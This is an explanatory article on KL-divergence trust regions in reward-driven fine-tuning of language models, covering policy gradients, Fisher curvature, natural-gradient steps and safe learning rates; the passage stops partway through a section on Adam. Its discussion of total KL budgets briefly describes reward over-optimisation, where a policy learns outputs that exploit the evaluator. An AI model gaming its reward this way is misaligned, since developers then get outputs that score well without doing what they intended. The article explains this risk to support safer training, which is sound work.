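# KL trust regions in reward-driven fine-tuning: how a divergence budget limits the size of an update

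## What does reward-driven fine-tuning change, and what does a KL budget measure?

Reward-driven fine-tuning is a stage in training generative models such as chatbots and image generators. It starts with a model that can already produce plausible outputs, scores a sample of those outputs with a number called the reward, and adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers usually limit how far this adjustment can shift the model's output probabilities. The standard measure of the shift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced in 1951. A KL budget is a cap on this divergence, and a KL trust region is the set of models that stay under the cap.

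### From a prompt to a reward

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It reads a prompt $x$ and the tokens produced so far, and computes one number, a logit, for every entry in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. The model draws a token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats, until it draws the token that marks the end of the response. The RLHF Book's *Definitions & Background* writes the probability of a whole sequence as the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a response $y$ of $T$ tokens,

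$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$ and $\theta$ for the model's parameters. Three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8 make a response with probability 0.36. Reinforcement learning researchers call the distribution $\pi_\theta$ a policy, and it is what fine-tuning changes.

Lambert's online textbook chapter *Reinforcement Learning* describes the training loop. The policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, a reward model scores them, and an optimiser takes a gradient step based on the scores. The reward model is a second neural network, which developers train on human comparisons to predict which of two responses people would prefer. Training a policy with such a reward model is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). For mathematics and code, the reward model can be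 replaced with a checker, a program that compares the final answer with the known one or runs the code against tests. Either way, each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ gets a single number $R(x,y)$.

### The policy gradient

The optimiser's aim is to raise the expected reward, $J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[R(x,y)]$. A checker has no useful derivative, so ordinary differentiation through the reward is out. But $\theta$ affects the expected reward only through the probabilities of the responses, and since $\nabla\pi_\theta=\pi_\theta\nabla\log\pi_\theta$,

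$$\nabla J=\sum_y R(x,y)\,\nabla\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

This is the policy gradient. The right-hand side is an average over the policy's own responses, so we can estimate it from a batch of samples.

Subtracting a constant from every reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because the probabilities of all responses sum to one, which makes their gradients sum to zero. Subtracting the policy's average reward on the prompt gives the advantage, which is how much better a response scored than the policy usually does on that prompt. Suppose the model answers a problem four times and the checker accepts two of the answers. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average is 0.5, and the advantages are +0.5 for the correct answers and −0.5 for the wrong ones. A small enough step along the gradient makes the correct answers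 more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

How much an update changes a response's probability depends on the step size, which is not part of the formula. Suppose the model chooses between two tokens, A and B, and its only parameters are their two logits, which start out equal, so each token has a probability of 50%. The model samples A, with an advantage of +0.5. The gradient of $\log\pi(A)$ is +0.5 for A's logit and −0.5 for B's, so after multiplying by the advantage, a learning rate of 0.08 moves the logits by +0.02 and −0.02, and the probability of A rises to 51%. A learning rate of 8 moves the logits in the same direction but by +2 and −2, so a single sampled response raises the probability of A to 98%.

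### KL divergence and its two orders

To cap such jumps one needs a measure of how much the probabilities moved. The KL divergence between distributions $P$ and $Q$ is the average log ratio of their probabilities, with the average taken under $P$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}\left[\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}\right].$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the distributions agree and positive otherwise.

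It also depends on the order. Let $P$ give two outcomes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and let $Q$ give them 0.5 each. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=0.9\ln\tfrac{0.9}{0.5}+0.1\ln\tfrac{0.1}{0.5}\approx0.368,$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=0.5\ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.9}+0.5\ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.1}\approx0.511.$$

$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ is larger because $Q$ puts half its weight on an outcome that $P$ makes rare. In general, the divergence is large when the first distribution often produces outcomes that the second makes very unlikely, and it is infinite if the second gives them zero probability. Lambert applies this to fine-tuning in *Lecture 10* of a 2026 course on post-training. With the policy first and the original model second, the divergence is high when the policy puts probability where the original would not, while in the reverse order it is high when the policy stops producing what the original produced.

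The order of the two policies in the KL divergence hardly matters when the change is small. Moving a probability from 50% to 51% gives a KL divergence of 0.0002 nats in either order, while moving it from 50% to 98% gives 0.60 nats with the new policy first.

### From tokens to whole responses

Since the probability of a response is a product, the log ratio for a response is a sum of log ratios, one for each token. Averaging over responses from $\pi_\theta$ gives the chain rule for KL divergence, here with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the model the policy is being compared to:

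$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) gives the version of the identity for responses of random length, where the sum runs to the end of the response. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) points out that the identity is exact only if the probabilities include the decision to stop. Treating the end marker as a vocabulary entry meets this condition.

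A per-token divergence of 0.0002 nats adds up to 0.1 nats over a 500-token response. Anyone comparing published KL figures has to know whether each figure is per token or per response, because here the two differ by a factor of 500.

Because of the expectation over $y_{<t}$, the token divergences count only in contexts that the distribution named first reaches. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026), on training a student model to match a teacher, shows that swapping the order therefore changes whose responses are averaged over, as well as the divergence at each token. Changing one token's probabilities also changes which contexts come later, and so changes the later terms of the sum. Tang and Munos found that common loss functions used in training, which add up a separate loss for each token, omit this effect and give at best part of the gradient of the response KL.

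The total divergence for a response also doesn't show which tokens changed. Five hundred tokens that each move from 50% to 51% add up to 0.1 nats, and one token that moves from 50% to 72% while the other 499 don't change gives the same total. A cap on every token's divergence is stricter. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the fact that if no context has a token divergence above some value, the total over a stretch of text is at most that value times the number of tokens.

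Real fine-tuning looks more like the single large move. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions of it trained by reinforcement learning with a checker. It measured how much the next-token distributions differed along the fine-tuned models' own answers to competition mathematics problems. In the version trained with DAPO, a recipe without a KL penalty, more than 83% of token positions showed almost no divergence from the original. In the SimpleRL version, which was trained under tighter constraints, the share was above 98%. The paper used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is related to KL but symmetric and bounded, so these numbers can't be converted into KL in nats. The few positions that changed had a large effect on accuracy. Putting a small number of the original model's token choices back into the fine-tuned model's answers brought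 accuracy down to the original level.

The KL divergence also doesn't distinguish a change of substance from a change of phrasing. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* considers an agent whose text is decoded into actions by a program. It splits the response KL into the divergence between the distributions over actions and the average divergence in wording among texts that decode to the same action. A model that makes the same decisions in different words therefore still uses some of its KL budget.

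### Three policies and two budgets

Fine-tuning involves three policies. The base model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which many papers call the reference model, is the fixed model from which training starts. The sampling policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the version that generated the current batch of responses. The policy being trained, $\pi_\theta$, begins each update as a copy of the sampling policy and moves away from it as the optimiser takes one or more gradient steps on the batch. The updated policy then becomes the sampling policy and generates the next batch.

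The step budget $\delta$ is the largest KL divergence allowed between the policy before and after one update. The total budget is the largest KL divergence allowed between the base model and the fine-tuned policy. Both budgets limit the same quantity at the first update, because the policy before that update is the base model, but they limit different quantities from the second update on.

The KL divergences of individual updates do not add up to the divergence between the first and last policies. Suppose ten updates raise a token's probability from 50% to 60%, one percentage point at a time. Each update has a divergence of about 0.0002 nats, and the ten sum to about 0.002, but the divergence between the 60% policy and the 50% policy is 0.020 nats, ten times as much. The total can exceed the sum because KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct route is never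 longer than a detour. The total can also be smaller than the sum. If a policy moves up one point and then back down, each update has a positive divergence, but the policy ends where it began. A KL budget for each step therefore puts no useful limit on total drift unless the number of updates is also capped.

There are two reasons to set a KL budget. The samples come from the old policy, so they are a poor guide to how a very different policy would score. The reward is also an imperfect measure of what the developers want, so a policy optimized far enough for reward may produce bad outputs that score well.

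Part of the sampling problem is that batches drawn from the old policy can miss responses the new policy often gives. A response with a probability of 0.1% under the old policy appears in only about 6% of batches of 64. If the new policy raises that probability to 30%, most batches still contain no example of it. The step budget addresses this problem. The total budget addresses the faulty reward, which Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, describe as a risk of favouring outputs that exploit the evaluator instead of improving the response. Lambert's *Regularization* calls it over-optimisation when a model learns so much from one reward that its performance elsewhere drops.

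Developers do not always want both a total budget and a step budget. Lambert's lecture shows a run on the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo 2 with no penalty for distance from the base model. Over about a million sampled responses, the reward from the checker rose, while the divergence from the base model rose and then fluctuated. Lambert calls the curve healthy. Several 2026 recipes for tool-using models, including GLM-5 and Kimi K3, have also dropped the penalty, and concern has shifted to drift from the sampling policy. Lambert's explanation, which is a practitioner's judgement, is that checkers are much harder to over-optimise than reward models. This fits the different purposes of the two budgets, because a better reward weakens the case for a total budget but not for a step budget.

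### Where the trust region comes from

The idea of a step budget is older than language models. Numerical optimisation methods often minimise a simple approximation of a complicated function, usually a quadratic built around the current point. The approximation is good near that point but can be badly wrong further away, so Goldfeld, Quandt and Trotter were already restricting the step in 1966. The term "trust region" seems to date from D. C. Sorensen's 1982 paper, *Newton's method with a model trust region modification*.

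Nocedal and Wright's textbook chapter *Trust-Region Methods* gives the standard procedure, which minimises the approximation only over points within a radius $\Delta$ of the current one. It then divides the actual improvement by the improvement the approximation predicted. If the ratio is below a quarter, the procedure cuts the radius to a quarter of its size. If the ratio is above three quarters and the step reached the boundary, it doubles the radius, up to a maximum. Otherwise it keeps the radius unchanged. Too small a radius rules out good steps, and too large a one produces steps that the procedure has to reject.

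In fine-tuning, the function being approximated is the expected reward, and the approximation is the surrogate objective, which estimates the new policy's reward from the old policy's samples. The step budget $\delta$ corresponds to the radius. A total budget is a separate matter because the textbook's ratio compares only predicted reward with actual reward. If a policy exploits a flaw in the reward exactly as predicted, the ratio is 1 and the procedure enlarges the region.

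The textbook radius is an ordinary length in parameter space, which is a poor measure of how much a policy changes. In the example with tokens A and B, moving the logits by +2 and −2 raises the probability of A from 50% to 98%, a KL divergence of 0.60 nats. Moving both logits by +2 covers the same length, but the KL divergence is zero because softmax ignores a constant added to every logit. The NEOS Guide's *Trust-Region Methods* allows for a scaling matrix that stretches the region in some directions and squeezes it in others. For small steps, the Fisher information matrix, derived from KL divergence, can serve as that scaling matrix.

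## Why does KL divergence grow with the square of a small step?

Raising a token's probability from 50% to 60% instead of 51% moves it ten times as far, but the KL divergence grows a hundredfold, from 0.0002 to 0.020 nats. Any smooth policy behaves like this close to its starting point. If $\Delta$ is the change in the parameters, then for small $\Delta$

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\theta+\Delta})\approx\tfrac12\,\Delta^\top F\,\Delta,$$

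where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, a square table with one row and one column for every parameter. Doubling $\Delta$ quadruples the right-hand side. *Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms* (2011) credits this expansion to Kullback and uses it to define a distance: two neighbouring policies are $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ apart. On that scale a step budget of $\delta$ nats is a radius of $\sqrt{2\delta}$.

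### Value, slope and curvature

Fix a prompt and write the divergence as a function of the parameter change:

$$D(\Delta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\big[\log\pi_\theta(y)-\log\pi_{\theta+\Delta}(y)\big].$$

The weights in this average come from the old policy, so only the second logarithm depends on $\Delta$. Expanding $D$ to second order around $\Delta=0$ requires its value, slope, and Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) at that point.

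The value is zero, because the two logarithms agree. The slope is

$$\nabla D(0)=-\sum_y\pi_\theta(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)=-\sum_y\nabla\pi_\theta(y)=-\nabla 1=0.$$

Individual probabilities change at first order, but they sum to one, so the gains and losses cancel and the slope of the KL divergence at $\Delta=0$ is zero. The slope must also be zero because KL divergence is never negative and equals zero at $\Delta=0$, which makes that point a minimum.

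For the Hessian, differentiate the logarithm twice:

$$\nabla^2\log\pi_\theta=\frac{\nabla^2\pi_\theta}{\pi_\theta}-\nabla\log\pi_\theta\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta^\top.$$

Averaging the first term under $\pi_\theta$ gives $\sum_y\nabla^2\pi_\theta(y)$, which is zero for the same reason as before. The minus sign in $D$ turns the other term positive:

$$\nabla^2D(0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)^\top\big]=F.$$

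With no constant term and no linear term, the expansion starts at $\tfrac12\Delta^\top F\Delta$.

$\Delta^\top\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)$ is the first-order change in the log probability of $y$, so $\tfrac12\Delta^\top F\Delta$ is half the mean squared change in log probability. If one of two outcomes goes from 50% to 51%, the two log probabilities change by about +0.02 and −0.02. The mean square is about 0.0004, and half of that is 0.0002.

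The gradient of a response's log probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probability gradients. Each token's gradient averages to zero given the text before it, so the cross terms between different tokens also average to zero. The Fisher matrix of the response is therefore the sum of the Fisher matrices of its tokens, averaged over the contexts that the old policy reaches.

$F$ is an average over outputs sampled from the policy. A common substitute, the empirical Fisher, averages over the outputs in a dataset instead. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2019) shows that the two agree if the data follow the model's own distribution, as responses freshly sampled from the policy do. The policy gradient multiplies the gradients by advantages, but $F$ has to leave the advantages out because it describes how the policy's distribution changes with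 its parameters, which doesn't depend on reward.

### Why the order starts to matter at the third power

Swapping the order gives the same Hessian. The quickest way to see this is to let $u(y)=\pi_{\theta+\Delta}(y)/\pi_\theta(y)-1$ be the relative change in the probability of $y$. Its average under the old policy is zero. Expanding the logarithm in each divergence gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\theta+\Delta})=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[\tfrac12u^2-\tfrac13u^3+\dots\big],$$

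$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\theta+\Delta}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[\tfrac12u^2-\tfrac16u^3+\dots\big].$$

Both orderings of the divergence have the average of $\tfrac12u^2$ as their leading term. To first order, $u$ is the change in log probability, so both start with $\tfrac12\Delta^\top F\Delta$. They first differ in the cubic term, where the divergence with the old policy first is smaller by a sixth of the average of $u^3$. If a few outcomes gain a lot in relative terms while many lose a little, that average is positive, and putting the new policy first gives the larger divergence.

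*Towards a Canonical Divergence within Information Geometry* (2018) finds that a wider class of divergences also have the same quadratic term as their reversed versions but a different cubic term. The coefficients are especially simple for exponential families, the distributions whose log probability is linear in the parameters apart from a normalising term. For these families, *Stochastic Processes as Non-Metric Geodesics in Information Geometry* (Koide and van de Venn, 2026) gives the cubic term of $\mathrm{KL}(\text{old}\,\|\,\text{new})$ as one sixth of the third moment of the change in log probability. For $\mathrm{KL}(\text{new}\,\|\,\text{old})$, the factor is one third.

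### Token scores under a softmax

A language model's parameters affect its next token only through the logits, and there the curvature has a form that is easy to compute. Suppose the optimiser proposes an update and applies a fraction $a$ of it. Let $\dot z_v$ be the rate at which the logit of token $v$ changes as $a$ rises from zero. At temperature $\tau$ the softmax divides every logit by $\tau$ before exponentiating, so the log probability of token $v$ changes at the rate

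$$\frac{1}{\tau}\Big(\dot z_v-\sum_w p_w\dot z_w\Big).$$

A token gains probability only if its logit rises faster than the probability-weighted average. The mean square of these rates is a variance, and halving it gives the formula that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LoGRA*, use to predict the KL divergence of an update before applying it:

$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\frac{a^2}{2\tau^2}\,\mathrm{Var}_{v\sim p}\big[\dot z_v\big].$$

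For example, suppose an update at temperature 1 changes the logits of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 by +0.1, 0 and −0.1. The variance of these changes, weighted by the tokens' probabilities, is 0.0061, so the formula gives an estimate of 0.00305 nats. The exact value of KL(old ‖ new) is 0.00300. Doubling the update raises the exact value to 0.0118, a little less than four times as much. If every logit rises by the same amount, the variance and the divergence are both zero.

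### Working with F without storing it

For a model with 7 billion parameters, $F$ has about $5\times10^{19}$ entries. No computer could hold it, but training doesn't need the entries.

The variance formula is enough to predict the KL divergence of one proposed update. Forward-mode differentiation along the update gives the rates $\dot z_v$ for each context. Applying the formula to these rates gives one number per context, and the average over contexts is $\tfrac12\Delta^\top F\Delta$.

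Some methods also require the product $Fv$, where $v$ is a vector of parameter changes. The calculation starts the same way, with the rates at which the logits change along $v$. It subtracts the probability-weighted mean from each rate, multiplies the result by the probability of its token, and divides by $\tau^2$. Backpropagating the results from the logits to the parameters gives $Fv$, which has one entry per parameter.

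The conjugate gradient method solves $Fx=g$ using a series of such products, so it can apply the inverse of $F$ without forming the matrix. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), which introduced TRPO, reports that this procedure and the line search after it take only slightly more computation than the gradient itself. Its networks were small by current standards, with 33,500 parameters in the one for Atari games.

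### A coin with a budget of 0.01

A biased coin shows where the approximation goes wrong. Let its only parameter be the log-odds of heads, $\varphi=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The derivative of the log probability with respect to $\varphi$ is $1-p$ for heads and $-p$ for tails, so

$$F=p(1-p)^2+(1-p)p^2=p(1-p).$$

All of TRPO's original experiments used a budget of 0.01 nats. Solving $\tfrac12p(1-p)\Delta^2=0.01$ gives an allowed change in log-odds of 0.28 for a fair coin and 1.42 for a coin that lands heads 99% of the time. The quadratic approximation gives 0.01 nats for every step in the table below, but the exact KL divergences differ.

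| Starting probability | Change in log-odds | New probability | KL(old ‖ new) | KL(new ‖ old) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +0.283 | 57.0% | 0.00997 | 0.00990 |
| 99% | +1.421 | 99.76% | 0.0066 | 0.0042 |
| 99% | −1.421 | 95.98% | 0.0167 | 0.0261 |

For the fair coin, the quadratic prediction is nearly perfect in both orders of the KL divergence. For the 99% coin with the old policy first, an upward step uses two thirds of the budget, and a downward step of the same length exceeds it by two thirds. With the new policy first, the downward step uses more than two and a half times the budget.

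This happens because the formula treats the curvature at the start as constant over the whole step. The curvature is 0.0099 at a probability of 99%. It falls to 0.0024 at 99.76%, because the probability of a nearly certain coin barely changes with further changes in its log-odds, and rises to 0.039 at 95.98%. So the formula assumes too much curvature for the upward step and too little for the downward step.

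The third derivative measures this change in curvature. *Self-concordant analysis for logistic regression* (Bach, 2009) gives it as $p(1-p)(1-2p)$, which is zero at 50% and negative above 50%. A fair coin therefore has no cubic error. For the 99% coin, the cubic term is about 0.0046. Subtracting it for the upward step and adding it for the downward step changes the two predictions to 0.0054 and 0.0146. Higher powers of $\Delta$ account for the remaining difference from the exact values.

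Dividing the cubic term by the quadratic one gives a relative error of about $|1-2p|\,|\Delta|/3$. The accuracy of the approximation depends on how far the log-odds move, and a small KL budget does not guarantee a small move. At a probability of 99%, a budget of 0.01 nats allows a step large enough that the cubic error is 46%. Cutting the budget to 0.0001 nats shrinks the step tenfold and the error to under 5%. The approximation is least accurate for rare outcomes, because their log-odds can shift a long way with only a small increase in KL.

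Bach also derived limits that hold for steps of any size. They rest on the fact that the third derivative of the logistic function never exceeds its second derivative in absolute value. For the coin they read

$$F\big(e^{-|\Delta|}+|\Delta|-1\big)\;\le\;\mathrm{KL}(\text{old}\,\|\,\text{new})\;\le\;F\big(e^{|\Delta|}-|\Delta|-1\big).$$

At 99% and a step of 1.42, the limits are 0.0066 and 0.0170, and the exact values are very close to them. Bach was analysing statistical regression, which uses the same function.

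Where the curvature stays constant, the quadratic formula is exact at any distance. A Gaussian policy with a fixed standard deviation $\sigma$ is such a case: moving its mean by $m$ gives a divergence of exactly $m^2/2\sigma^2$ in either order. In a lecture note, van Heeswijk (2022), in *Natural Policy Gradients In Reinforcement Learning Explained*, compares a shift of 1 in the mean at $\sigma=0.3$ with the same shift at $\sigma=3$. The parameters move equally far, yet the divergences are 5.56 and 0.056 nats. (The note prints 0.817 and 0.023, which do not fit the formula.)

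### Conditions and the size of the remainder

The derivation assumes that the old and new policies can produce the same set of outcomes, and that derivatives can move inside the average. A softmax satisfies the first assumption because it gives every token a positive probability, and a finite vocabulary satisfies the second. Truncated sampling, which discards the least likely tokens, can violate the first. If an update causes truncation to discard a token that the old policy could produce, $\mathrm{KL}(\text{old}\,\|\,\text{new})$ is infinite, no matter how small the update is.

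To bound the error, the log probabilities must also have three continuous derivatives near the starting point. Then

$$\Big|\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\theta+\Delta})-\tfrac12\Delta^\top F\Delta\Big|\le\frac{M}{6}\,\|\Delta\|^3,$$

where $M$ is the largest third derivative of the divergence, in any direction, along the step. Halving the step divides the quadratic term by four and the bound on the error by eight, so relative accuracy improves in proportion as steps shrink. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) uses a cubic bound of this kind for the reverse order.

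*Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (Melo, Abate and Gal, 2025) reaches the same cubic order from a different assumption, that $F$ changes at most in proportion to the distance moved. The proof assumes that the second derivative of the divergence at each point along the step equals $F$ at that point. This is correct for the coin and for any model whose logits are linear in its parameters. In a deep network it holds only at the start, because at later points the second derivative is still averaged under the old policy but uses the new policy's log probabilities. Bounding the third derivatives of the divergence itself, as above, repairs the argument. None of these derivations gives a value of $M$ for a real network, so they establish that the approximation is safe for small enough steps, but not how small the steps must be.

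For changes in the logits, the divergence has an upper bound that involves no unknown constant. *Provable and Practical In-Context Policy Optimization for Self-Improvement* (2026) writes the softmax Fisher matrix as $\mathrm{Diag}(p)-pp^\top$ and bounds the divergence by a quarter of the squared length of the logit change, for changes of any size. The bound is loose for confident predictions. For the 99% coin and a step of 1.42 in the log-odds, it is 0.25 nats.

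### How accurate the approximation is in training

*EPIC* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) bases its limits for policy drift on the exact divergence instead of the quadratic form. It works with prefixes, the portions of a response up to a given token. If the new policy makes a prefix $r$ times as likely as the sampling policy did, the prefix contributes $r-1-\log r$ to the divergence, and the average of these contributions under the sampling policy is exactly $\mathrm{KL}(\text{old}\,\|\,\text{new})$. The quadratic form replaces each contribution with $\tfrac12(\log r)^2$, which is 0.240 whether a prefix becomes twice or half as likely. The exact contributions are 0.307 and 0.193, so the quadratic form is 22% too low when the probability doubles and 24% too high when it halves.

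The two errors have opposite signs, so they partly cancel in an average over many prefixes. Also, an error of 25% in the divergence changes the length of the permitted step by only about 12%. But the errors grow with the drift. For a prefix that becomes four times as likely, the quadratic form is 40% too low.

A second source of error is that many methods replace $F$ with an approximation that is easier to compute. Gebotys, Wong and Clausi (2022), in *Understanding the Effects of Second-Order Approximations in Natural Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, compared five such approximations on seven simulated control tasks, with ten random seeds each. TENGraD, which ignores interactions between layers but is exact within each one, had the best average score, 85.7 on a normalised scale. The method based on matrix-vector products and conjugate gradients came second with 68.7 and was the most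 consistent across seeds. Keeping only the diagonal of $F$ scored 12.5, and some of those runs diverged late in training. No method won on every task, and TENGraD took about 40% longer than the others. The scores measure how well the trained policies performed, so they are only indirect evidence about errors in nats.

In the original TRPO experiments, the policy improved at similar rates whether $F$ was computed as the Hessian of the KL divergence or estimated from the gradients of sampled actions' log-probabilities. This fits the derivation, in which the two are equal on average.

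Even a rough version of $F$ can be useful for large language models. Melo and colleagues estimated $\tfrac12\Delta^\top F\Delta$ from only the final layer's weights while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems. With five times the usual learning rate and batches a twelfth of the usual size, the standard methods collapsed to below the base model's accuracy. Their estimated policy shifts were large and abrupt, while those in stable runs were small and smooth. When the researchers excluded tokens whose predicted effect on the policy or the objective exceeded preset limits, training stayed stable at the same settings, and the share of excluded tokens peaked at about 8%. The estimate separated stable updates from damaging ones in these runs, but it omits the parameters in every other layer, so it isn't the actual divergence in nats.

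## How far can one gradient step go within the budget?

The policy gradient $g$ gives the direction in which expected reward rises fastest, but not how far to move. In supervised learning, a step that is too long does limited harm because the training data stay the same and later steps can correct it. In reinforcement learning, as van Heeswijk points out, the updated policy generates the next batch of data, so a bad update may leave little in that batch to learn from.

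A step budget settles the distance. Replace the gain in reward with its linear approximation and the KL divergence with its quadratic one. The best update within a budget of $\delta$ nats then solves

$$\max_\Delta\; g^\top\Delta\quad\text{subject to}\quad\tfrac12\Delta^\top F\Delta\le\delta.$$

### The best step

A linear gain has no peak, so the best step uses the whole budget. A Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ puts a price on each nat, which turns the problem into maximising

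$$g^\top\Delta-\lambda\big(\tfrac12\Delta^\top F\Delta-\delta\big).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $g=\lambda F\Delta$, so $\Delta=F^{-1}g/\lambda$. Putting this into the constraint gives $g^\top F^{-1}g/(2\lambda^2)=\delta$, which fixes $\lambda$. The step and its predicted gain are

$$\Delta^*=\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{g^\top F^{-1}g}}\;F^{-1}g,\qquad g^\top\Delta^*=\sqrt{2\delta\,g^\top F^{-1}g}.$$

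The vector $F^{-1}g$ is the natural gradient. The gain grows with the square root of the budget, so quadrupling the budget only doubles the gain. The multiplier equals $\sqrt{g^\top F^{-1}g/2\delta}$. It is the extra reward predicted per additional nat, and it falls as the budget grows.

For a fair coin that earns a reward of 1 for heads, $g$ and $F$ are both 0.25, so the natural gradient is 1. With a budget of 0.01 nats, the step changes the log-odds by 0.283, as in the earlier coin table. The predicted gain is 0.071, and the true gain is 0.070.

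Adding a constant to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so $F$ is singular and has no inverse. A solution still exists because a direction that leaves every probability unchanged also leaves the reward unchanged, so $g$ has no component along it. This may not hold exactly when $g$ and $F$ are estimated from samples, and programs usually add a small multiple of the identity matrix to $F$ before inverting it. OpenAI's tutorial page on TRPO, also titled *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, uses a default multiple of 0.1 and suggests budgets such as 0.01 or 0.05 nats. Those budgets are averages per action, so for a language model they would correspond to nats per token.

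### Why the plain gradient wastes budget

Suppose a policy flips a copper coin and a silver coin, both fair, and earns one point for each head. One parameter is the log-odds of the copper coin. The other is a tenth of the log-odds of the silver coin, so a unit change in it moves those log-odds by 10. The gradient is 0.25 for copper and 2.5 for silver, and $F$ has diagonal entries of 0.25 and 25.

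With a budget of 0.01 nats, the natural gradient step raises both coins' log-odds by 0.2, using 0.005 nats on each, for a predicted gain of 0.1 points. A plain gradient step with the same KL divergence raises silver's log-odds by 0.283 and copper's by 0.003, for a predicted gain of 0.071 points. The plain gradient uses almost the whole budget on silver only because of the units of silver's parameter. The natural gradient step changes the policy in the same way whatever the units.

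If $F$'s curvature is 100 times greater in its most sensitive direction than in its least sensitive one, a plain gradient step can achieve as little as a fifth of the best predicted gain for the same KL.

*Compatible Natural Gradient Policy Search* (2019) shows that the natural gradient gives the exact trust-region solution, not just a local approximation, for parameters that enter the log probability linearly. For parameters that enter nonlinearly, such as a network's hidden-layer weights, the solution is only approximate. The simplest linear case is a policy with a separate logit for every possible response. There the natural gradient is the list of advantages, so the step changes each response's logit in proportion to its advantage.

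### The largest safe learning rate

Most training runs don't compute $F^{-1}g$. Consider first a plain gradient step $\eta g$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Its KL divergence is about $\tfrac12\eta^2g^\top Fg$, so it stays within the budget only if

$$\eta\le\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{g^\top Fg}}.$$

In the earlier example with tokens A and B, a single sample gave a gradient of +0.25 for A's logit and −0.25 for B's. Here $g^\top Fg$ is 0.0625, so a budget of 0.01 nats allows a learning rate of up to 0.57. The example's rate of 0.08 is well within this limit, while its rate of 8 is about 14 times the limit.

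The largest learning rate that stays within the budget depends on the current gradient. If the next batch gives a gradient twice as long in the same direction, that maximum rate halves, and keeping the old rate quadruples the update's KL.

Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, derive the same expression for the KL of a plain step and then bound it by

$$\tfrac12\eta^2\,\mathbb{E}[A^2]\,(\mathrm{tr}\,F)^2,$$

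where $A$ is the advantage and $\mathrm{tr}\,F$ is the sum of $F$'s diagonal entries. They use the bound to argue for shrinking very large advantages. For tokens A and B it is exact. In a large network it would be far too high to set a learning rate with, because the trace adds up the curvature over billions of parameters, while an update moves in only one direction.

Developers mostly choose a cautious fixed learning rate by trial and error. Melo and colleagues describe typical language-model recipes as using a rate of $3\times10^{-6}$ or less, with thousands of responses per update. Such small updates require more computation because each needs its own large batch.

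Other methods use $F$ with less computation. *Rank-1 Approximation of Inverse Fisher for Natural Policy Gradients* (2026) replaces the full inverse with a much simpler matrix. It reports faster convergence on simulated control tasks than plain gradients, the Adam optimiser or trust-region methods that approximate the natural gradient with conjugate gradients.

*ISOPO* (Abrahamsen, 2025) avoids inverting the Fisher matrix $F$. The Fisher length of a parameter change $\Delta$ is $\sqrt{\Delta^\top F\Delta}$, which equals $\sqrt{2\delta}$ for a step of $\delta$ nats. The method divides the gradient of each response's log probability by an estimate of that gradient's Fisher length, then multiplies the result by the response's advantage. In a test on grade-school mathematics with a Qwen3 model of 0.6 billion parameters, dividing by Fisher length and dividing by ordinary length had both raised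 the validation score after 50 steps, but only the Fisher version had reduced the drift from the initial policy.

That result comes from a few runs of one small model. Limiting each response's contribution also doesn't limit the whole update. If $n$ responses each contribute the same change, the KL of the combined update is $n^2$ times the KL of one change.

### Why a small gradient doesn't mean a small KL under Adam

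Most language-model training uses Adam or its variant AdamW. For every parameter, Adam keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient, called momentum, and a running average $v$ of the squared gradient. It moves the parameter by

$$\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt v+\epsilon},$$

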